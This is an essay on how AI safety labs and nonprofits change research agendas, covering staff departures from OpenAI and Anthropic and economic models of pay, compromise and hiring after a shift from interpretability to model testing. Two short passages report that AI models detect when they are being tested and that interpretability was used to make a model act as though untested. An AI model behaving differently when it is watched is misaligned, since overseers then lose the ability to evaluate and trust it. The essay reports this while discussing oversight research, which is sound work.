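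Those who continued with the old agenda may have been right. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the agenda's prospects are much better than most of the field believed. Researchers had thought that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which would make the neurons very hard to understand. Cammarata used to accept this but now thinks researchers misread the evidence. In one early image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were after ordinary improvements to the model's design.

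If Cammarata is right, the two teams may have moved away from full reverse-engineering just as it was becoming easier. Lindsey's argument would still partly hold, because it also rests on the need to catch misbehaving models now. But a director who had treated every defender of reverse-engineering as stubborn would have lost people with good reasons to continue.

### OpenAI's safety staff

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 after a dispute about mission drift. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees said the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some said that personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also played a part.

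OpenAI created its Superalignment team in 2023 and gave it four years to solve the alignment problem. OpenAI disbanded the team about a year later, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in 2024. Leike said that the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Leike complained about OpenAI's priorities, not about being told to study something else. If he meant what he said, he left because he thought the company was no longer giving the mission enough support. A mismatch with his skills doesn't explain his departure, because OpenAI hadn't asked him to do work he was bad at. Wanting higher pay doesn't explain it well either, since a raise wouldn't have given his team more computers.

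Other safety staff left more quietly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and only about 16 remained. He didn't think the departures were coordinated, and described "people sort of individually giving up". Kokotajlo was a critic of the company and his figures are approximate, but losing nearly half the group is a large loss. Those who remained may have disagreed with him, hoped to influence OpenAI from inside or wanted to keep their unvested shares.

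Miles Brundage left later that year, and OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team and moved its staff to other teams. According to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, he planned to work on AI policy for the rest of his career. He later founded AVERI, the auditing nonprofit. He kept the same goal after leaving OpenAI, as one would expect of someone with a broad mission. Demski also kept his agenda, but he might have done what Brundage did if he had been a policy expert.

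In *AI safety shake-up*, Barrett (2026) reported more departures in February 2026, when researchers responsible for safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within the same week, warning of risks. Their warnings suggest that they were worried about where the companies were heading more than annoyed by a new assignment, but they may still have had ordinary reasons for changing jobs.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

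Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. As Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight.

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from large amounts of data. He was therefore helping to make models more capable and was not a safety researcher in the usual sense. Anthropic had not redirected his work, and the company had not clearly changed direction in the four months he worked there. He told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said that models now detect when people are testing them, which makes them harder to monitor.

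His beliefs best explain his departure. He seems to have decided that his own project would be dangerous if it succeeded, so his θ was negative and market pay wasn't enough to keep him.

Leaving also cost Coxon money. Anthropic's staff receive their first shares after six months, and he left two months before he would have received his, in about November, when Anthropic went public. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which may have made the loss easier to bear, but he criticised OpenAI just as harshly. On the day of the share sale, he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters. Campaigning makes little use of his pretraining skills, so he wasn't keeping those up either.

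Several of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him and stayed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), quotes Dario Amodei's reply: "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Amodei then published a plan to keep building AI.

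Coxon's view of the danger alone can't explain why he left, since Hubinger and Amodei apparently shared much of it and stayed. They probably disagreed about what a person could achieve by staying. Success in Hubinger's job should make Anthropic's models safer, while success in Coxon's made them more powerful. Amodei can influence the whole company, and he had far more money at stake. Two people can therefore care equally about reducing AI risk and make opposite decisions about the same employer.

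### Highly paid researchers who stay and argue

Staff can also resist without leaving. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how some of the best-paid researchers in the world have been challenging their executives. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers openly criticised it. Employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. The company has since backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an auditing bill in California. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition about "pacing the frontier".

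Curi's sources may overstate the researchers' influence. OpenAI attributes its policy positions to how quickly its technology is advancing. People close to the companies also told Curi that executives had adapted to a political backlash and to safety incidents. Staff pressure was probably one cause among several.

Still, some of the researchers who resisted have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so people don't have to be underpaid to fight over an organisation's mission.

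High pay may even make it easier for staff to resist a change of direction. A researcher with several million dollars saved can risk losing her job, and the talent shortage that raised her pay also makes her employer reluctant to fire her. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. METR is short of qualified people too, so its staff might have similar leverage despite earning much less.

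The researchers' shares are a weak explanation for their behaviour. Stricter rules would probably lower a lab's value, so an employee who cared only about her shares should usually oppose them. She might make an exception for rules that hurt smaller rivals more, but that wouldn't explain why she would publicly criticise her own company.

On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi takes this as a sign that the company won't tolerate unlimited dissent, but if the allegation is true, the firings may have had nothing to do with arguing with executives.

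### Anthropic's changing workforce

A company's mission can also drift because it hires different people, even if nobody already there changes their mind. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many of them from effective altruism. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told her that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown.

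Besley and Ghatak's work on how motivation spreads would predict roughly this for a company that grows very fast. If Anthropic's culture interview fails to prevent it, the company may be able to change direction more easily because fewer staff would object. If employees don't protest, it could therefore mean that they are satisfied with the company's choices or that those who would have objected are now a small minority.

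People disagree about whether Anthropic has drifted from its mission. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company remains true to its vision and wants to make AI companies compete on safety by showing that a careful one can succeed commercially. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knows believe Anthropic is the company most likely to "get everyone killed".

The spokesperson describes building powerful models as a way to serve the mission. On that view, moving more staff onto this work would count as redirection, but Adler's acquaintances would call it mission drift. Both sides could want the same outcome, and an employee's reaction to being moved would depend on which side she believed.

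### People who left no public record

The redirections look much calmer than the disputes over mission drift, but this may be partly because of who wrote about them. Supporters of the change announced both interpretability teams' new priorities, and a colleague who disagreed could have moved to another team or employer without outsiders noticing. In the disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic, most public statements came from critics, while thousands of their colleagues said nothing. Redirection may therefore cause more conflict than it seems to, and mission drift may cause less.

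Until 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that barred them indefinitely from criticising the company or admitting that the agreements existed. Those who refused could lose shares that had vested. OpenAI later told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements, but by then some had presumably kept quiet about why they left.

These are also only a handful of cases, and nobody measured beforehand how strongly the staff identified with their agenda or employer. Asking Demski now how attached he was to his research in 2023 wouldn't settle this, because he has since had to defend that research to donors, which could have strengthened his attachment or changed how he remembers it.

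An outsider could correct some of the bias by starting with everyone who worked on a team before its change of direction. For example, they could list everyone who published with DeepMind's interpretability team in 2024, then find out where each person worked and what they studied two years later. A researcher who had quietly left to continue reverse-engineering models would then count as much as one who signed the announcement.

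## Ways to change direction without losing committed staff

A director who decides that testing models has become more important than interpretability has several ways to keep her interpretability team working well. She can compromise with the team on the agenda, explain the change differently or pay more. If that fails, she can hire people who prefer the new agenda. Most of these ideas come from economic models or studies of other workplaces, and all of them have drawbacks.

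### Meeting staff halfway

In the version of Besley and Ghatak's model that places missions on a line from 0 to 1, the employer can choose its mission. The employer and the worker each value success most when the mission matches their own ideal, and that value falls by half the square of the mission's distance from the ideal. Suppose the employer's ideal is 0.2, the worker's is 0.8, and the worker has poor alternatives to the job. Success is worth 0.7 to the employer at the employer's ideal and 0.3 to the worker at the worker's ideal.

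| Mission chosen | Value to employer (π) | Value to worker (θ) | Bonus | Effort | Employer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, the employer's ideal | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.168 |
| 0.5, halfway | 0.655 | 0.255 | 0.20 | 0.455 | 0.207 |
| 0.8, the worker's ideal | 0.52 | 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.168 |

The employer does best by choosing a mission halfway between its own ideal and the worker's. Moving there from its own ideal lowers the value the employer places on success by 0.045 and raises the value the worker places on it by 0.135, so their combined loss falls from 0.18 to 0.09. The employer does no better by insisting on its own ideal than by giving in completely. Halfway is also best if the worker has a job offer from a lab, because the employer still wants the sum of the two values, π + θ, to be as large as possible.

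The best compromise moves towards the worker's preferred direction if her mission is narrower than the employer's. With narrowness k, it lies at (0.2 + 0.8k)/(1 + k), which is about 0.57 when k is 1.6. When k is 0, the employer can choose the direction it prefers, which is 0.2.

This all depends on small moves away from an ideal causing very little loss. If every step causes the same loss, as in Akerlof and Kranton's account of identity, the combined loss is the same at every point between the two ideals, and a compromise gains nothing. If the first step causes the most loss, as it may for Myers's biomedical scientists, halfway is the worst place to stop.

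Some research projects serve two agendas. For example, Anthropic used interpretability to improve a test by adjusting a model's internal activity so that the model behaved as though nobody were testing it. But a nonprofit that just split its budget evenly between two agendas might do neither well.

The worker also has to trust the employer to keep to the compromise. Besley and Ghatak assume that the contract can specify the mission. If the employer can instead choose the mission after hiring her, it will choose 0.2, and the bonus that is best for it will rise back to 0.29. They suggest that an employer might commit itself by becoming a nonprofit or by giving staff some say over the mission, and that trustees can help guard against mission drift. But trustees who can block a move towards revenue can probably also block a useful change of direction.

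### Hiring people who prefer the new agenda

The employer still gains more by hiring somebody who already shares its ideal than by compromising. In the example, a worker whose ideal was also 0.2 would raise the employer's expected gain to 0.25.

Besley and Ghatak expect morale to fall when an election changes a government agency's mission, then recover as people who share the new mission replace those who joined for the old one. They quote the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who wrote in 1989 that one way to change an organisation is to get it to "recruit a professional cadre whose values are congenial to those desiring the change". They also see a possible case for replacing officials when the government changes.

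The recovery could be slow. Suppose ten researchers with poor alternatives have θ = 0.2 for the old agenda and no interest in the new one, and that their employer values success at either at 0.7. When the employer switches, its expected gain from each researcher falls by about 40%, from 0.2025 to 0.1225. If two of the ten leave each year and people who want to do the new work replace them, the employer needs five years to return to its original expected gain. AI changes so quickly that the employer might well have changed direction again by then.

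Waiting for unhappy staff to leave may not work, since Spenkuch and colleagues found that few American civil servants quit when the other party took office. New recruits may also learn the old mission from the people they join. Wilson's word "cadre" suggests hiring a group together and giving them their own team, so that they can learn from one another instead. Besley and Ghatak mention promoting insiders as a way to preserve a mission, so an employer that wants to change its mission should perhaps hire the new team's leader from outside.

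Replacing people makes later recruitment harder if others expect it to happen again. A researcher who thinks a nonprofit will drop her agenda in two years has less reason to accept half her market pay now. METR also can't find enough qualified people as it is, whatever agenda they prefer.

### Hiring for a broad goal or a narrow one

An employer could try to avoid the problem by hiring only people who care about the goal and not much about the research agenda, but this may not save money. The two researchers described earlier have lab offers of $1 million, and each would work for $700,000 to reduce the risk from AI. One of them loves interpretability and would do that for $500,000. If she asks for $700,000 when the nonprofit moves her to testing, she is still the cheaper hire, because she cost less than the other researcher before the move and costs no more after it.

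So hiring for a broad mission pays only if people with narrow missions do something more damaging than ask for a raise when the agenda changes. Suppose the interpretability enthusiast would quit, and replacing her would cost $600,000 in recruitment and lost work. She saves the nonprofit $200,000 a year until she leaves, so she is the better hire if the agenda lasts more than three years.

A narrow focus can also make staff work harder. *Benefits of Narrow Business Strategies* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1994) explains why a company might turn down profitable business outside its main activity. Staff look for improvements only if they expect the company to use them, and a company with fewer activities has fewer competing ideas to use instead.

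Rotemberg and Saloner (1990) set out the argument in detail in an earlier version. Suppose an employee can work on an idea that has an 80% chance of success and would earn the company $100,000 if it succeeds. She needs $60,000 on average to make up for her effort, so the company must offer her a bonus of $75,000 if it uses the idea. The company keeps the other $25,000, or $20,000 on average allowing for failures.

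The company then opens a second business. Three times in ten, the staff there come up with an idea that would also work in the first business and earn $40,000. The company would rather use that idea and keep the $40,000 than use the employee's better idea and keep $25,000. She would now collect her bonus only 56% of the time, so she would need a bonus of about $107,000, which is more than her idea is worth. She stops trying, and the first business gains only $12,000 on average from new ideas. The company would be better off without the second business unless that business itself makes at least $8,000.

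Most safety nonprofits pay salaries rather than a bonus for each idea, so their leaders don't save money by rejecting a good one. A second version of the model, in which a company can afford only one idea, fits these nonprofits better. An interpretability researcher who expects the testing team to get all the computing power has little reason to spend months on a proposal. Rotemberg and Saloner mention a company whose managers preferred renovating an old plant to buying another firm, because a purchase would have brought in newcomers to compete with them for funds.

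They also doubt that narrow companies succeed just because their staff love the product. At a Fashion Institute of Technology meeting in the early 1960s, silk makers hissed at a textile executive who they felt had insulted silk. But the chairman of Indian Head Mills, which made many kinds of cloth, said "We have no emotional involvement", and his company did well too. Indian Head could presumably switch fabrics more easily than the silk makers.

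A broad organisation can get some of the benefits of narrowness by separating its activities. When Intel's planners rejected a proposal to make add-on boards for personal computers, the managers behind it got support from an internal venture programme, and the boards became a separate business. A safety nonprofit could similarly promise each team its staff and computing power for two years, then review every agenda at once. Researchers would know that their ideas had a fair chance until the review, and the director would keep the right to change direction. For people to believe the promise, she would have to keep funding even a poor agenda for up to two years.

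### Telling people what will stay the same

In *Visions of change as visions of continuity*, Venus, Stam and Van Knippenberg (2019) recommend that leaders who argue for a change also explain which essential features of the organisation will survive. They think the common approach of describing what is wrong with the present can backfire, because people who identify with an organisation fear that it will turn into something else.

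The first of two studies in the three researchers' own summary in Harvard Business Review (2018) surveyed 209 employees and their supervisors at organisations that had announced relocations, mergers, new products or other changes. Supervisors rated how far each employee supported the change. Employees were more supportive when leaders also stressed continuity, particularly if they felt uncertain about their work. The size of the change could partly explain this result, because leaders can promise continuity more easily when a change is small, and people accept small changes more readily anyway.

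The second study avoids this problem by using the same change for everyone. In it, 208 business students read a message about a new curriculum, supposedly from their dean. Half read only about the change, while the others also read that the school's identity would survive it. Background information made the outcome seem either fairly certain or very uncertain. The researchers measured support by how much the students helped draft a letter persuading others to back the plan. The promise of continuity again made more difference when the outcome seemed uncertain. However, helping with a letter takes little effort, and students leave the school within a few years whatever happens to its curriculum.

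*Bridging the Past, or Breaking From It?* (Kukula, Reinwald and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar message in a real organisation of firefighters. Its leaders were introducing diversity measures, some of which gave preference to under-represented groups in hiring or promotion. Firefighters outside those groups expected these measures to treat them less fairly, and so supported them less. A message that stressed continuity preserved much of their support. It seems to have worked mostly by easing their worry about losing out, rather than by protecting their sense of who they were. Interpretability researchers may likewise worry more about who will be promoted after a move to testing than about the nonprofit's identity, and a director could address the worry about promotions with specific promises.

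How safety researchers react to a change of direction depends on what they want to continue. A director who moves a team from interpretability to testing can truthfully say that the nonprofit still exists to reduce the risk from AI. This should reassure people who identify with the nonprofit or its goal, but it won't do much for someone who thinks of herself as an interpretability researcher, because the work she cares about is ending.

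A director who changes an organisation's direction would do better to explain why the change is necessary. Giessner (2011) studied 144 people affected by a merger. Among those who felt a break with the past, people who thought the merger was necessary identified more with the new organisation. MIRI took roughly this approach when it told the public that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. However, this argument is risky with experts, who may know enough to disagree.

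A lab that falsely promises its mission won't change would probably do more harm than one that says nothing. If it described a move towards revenue as part of the same mission, staff who believed it would feel cheated later and might not believe the next announcement, even if it was true.

### Paying people to accept the change

In Besley and Ghatak's model, when a change of mission makes a job less meaningful to a worker, how much of that loss the employer should make up with money depends on her alternatives. If a researcher has an offer from a lab, the employer has to make up the whole loss, and she then works as hard as before. If her alternatives are poor, the employer does best to make up only half, so she puts in less effort. Staff who stay after a redirection but work less hard may therefore be the ones without good alternatives.

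How long the extra pay must last depends on whether a researcher is worried about her skills or has lost her mission. A director who can't tell which could let staff choose between a two-year pay guarantee with retraining and severance that would fund a few months of the old work elsewhere. Those worried about their skills would probably take the guarantee, and those devoted to the old agenda the severance. Giving raises only to people who complain would be worse, because everyone would learn to complain.

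Extra money may also weaken whatever motivation is left, an effect economists call crowding out. The social scientist Richard Titmuss made a version of this argument about paying blood donors in 1970. Besley and Ghatak leave crowding out of their 2005 model.

Signs of crowding out appeared in the puzzle experiment and in Gerhards's study of humanitarian workers, but not in Carpenter and Gong's experiment, where students worked for only 15 minutes. No employer in these experiments raised people's pay to make up for dropping a mission they had joined for.

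Crowding out can be added to the model by assuming that each extra dollar of bonus destroys 50 cents' worth of a researcher's motivation. The researcher with a fairly broad mission (k = 0.4), who earned $667,000 and wanted $750,000 to move halfway along the line, would then want $833,000, a raise twice as large. The researcher with the narrowest mission (k = 1.6) would want $1 million with or without crowding out, because the move has left her no motivation to lose. An employer should therefore be most careful about offering money to people who still partly believe in the work.

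### Donors who want a different agenda

Sometimes a donor wants a nonprofit to change its agenda before the staff do. Donors usually choose organisations whose missions they already share, and Besley and Ghatak see no difficulty in that case. But Besley and Ghatak expect staff to lose motivation if a donor imposes a new mission as a condition of funding.

Resentment at a donor's condition can make a change much more expensive. In the earlier example, a donor had to cover a loss of 0.0425 to persuade the nonprofit to switch to testing. If resentment made the leaders and the researcher each value success at testing 0.05 less, the loss would rise to 0.08, and the donor would have to pay nearly twice as much.

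Besley and Ghatak give the example of President George W. Bush's 2001 plan to support religious charities with federal money, which some conservatives feared would undermine the churches' independence. They conjecture, but don't test, that nonprofits funded by endowments are generally more productive than those that depend on outside funders. Even if they are right, an endowment would let a nonprofit continue a hopeless agenda until the money ran out.

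A donor who thinks testing is neglected could instead fund people who already want to do it. Besley and Ghatak make a similar argument about schools. When a government imposes a compromise curriculum, heads and teachers work for a mission that none of them quite believes in. Effort rises in every school if the government instead lets schools choose, because teachers can join the ones they agree with. With ideals at 0.2 and 0.8 and the same values of success as before, two nonprofits would each gain 0.25 by following their own missions, compared with 0.207 each if a donor made both adopt a mission halfway between.

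Setting up a second organisation takes leaders and specialists, and the field is short of both. If the donor would rather keep the existing nonprofit, the donor could fund it without conditions and try to persuade the researchers that testing matters more than their current work. The DeepMind interpretability team changed its own agenda, and researchers who choose a new direction themselves have nobody to resent for it. The donor would have to accept that the researchers may not be persuaded.

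### What research organisations have tried

AI safety organisations have tried several of these measures, but without measuring how they affected staff. The best measurements come from elsewhere.

| Measure | Closest example in research | Evidence on how people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise mission | Interpretability teams at DeepMind and Anthropic moved to nearby work | Theory only |
| New recruitment | MIRI hired for policy and communication | Theory, with indirect evidence from civil servants |
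| Broad mission from the start | MIRI's leaders changed course several times | Theory only |
| Narrow strategy or protected teams | None known | Theory, with business anecdotes |
| Stressing continuity | DeepMind's team said its skills and tools would carry over | Experiments with students and firefighters |
| Extra money | NIH grants for chosen topics | Myers's estimates, for grants and not salaries |
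| Outside funder with its own agenda | The same NIH grants | Myers's estimates, for voluntary changes |

Applying for the NIH grants is voluntary, so they probably attract the scientists who least mind changing topic. A director who needs only part of her team for the new agenda could likewise ask for volunteers.

Among the four hypothetical researchers, whose missions differ in how narrow they are, moving two at random would cost an average of about $310,000 a year in extra pay. Moving the two with the broadest missions would cost about $83,000 in total if she could pay each only what they needed, or about $167,000 if she had to give both the same raise. The other two could continue with interpretability, so the nonprofit would still have people who knew the subject if testing turned out to be the worse choice.
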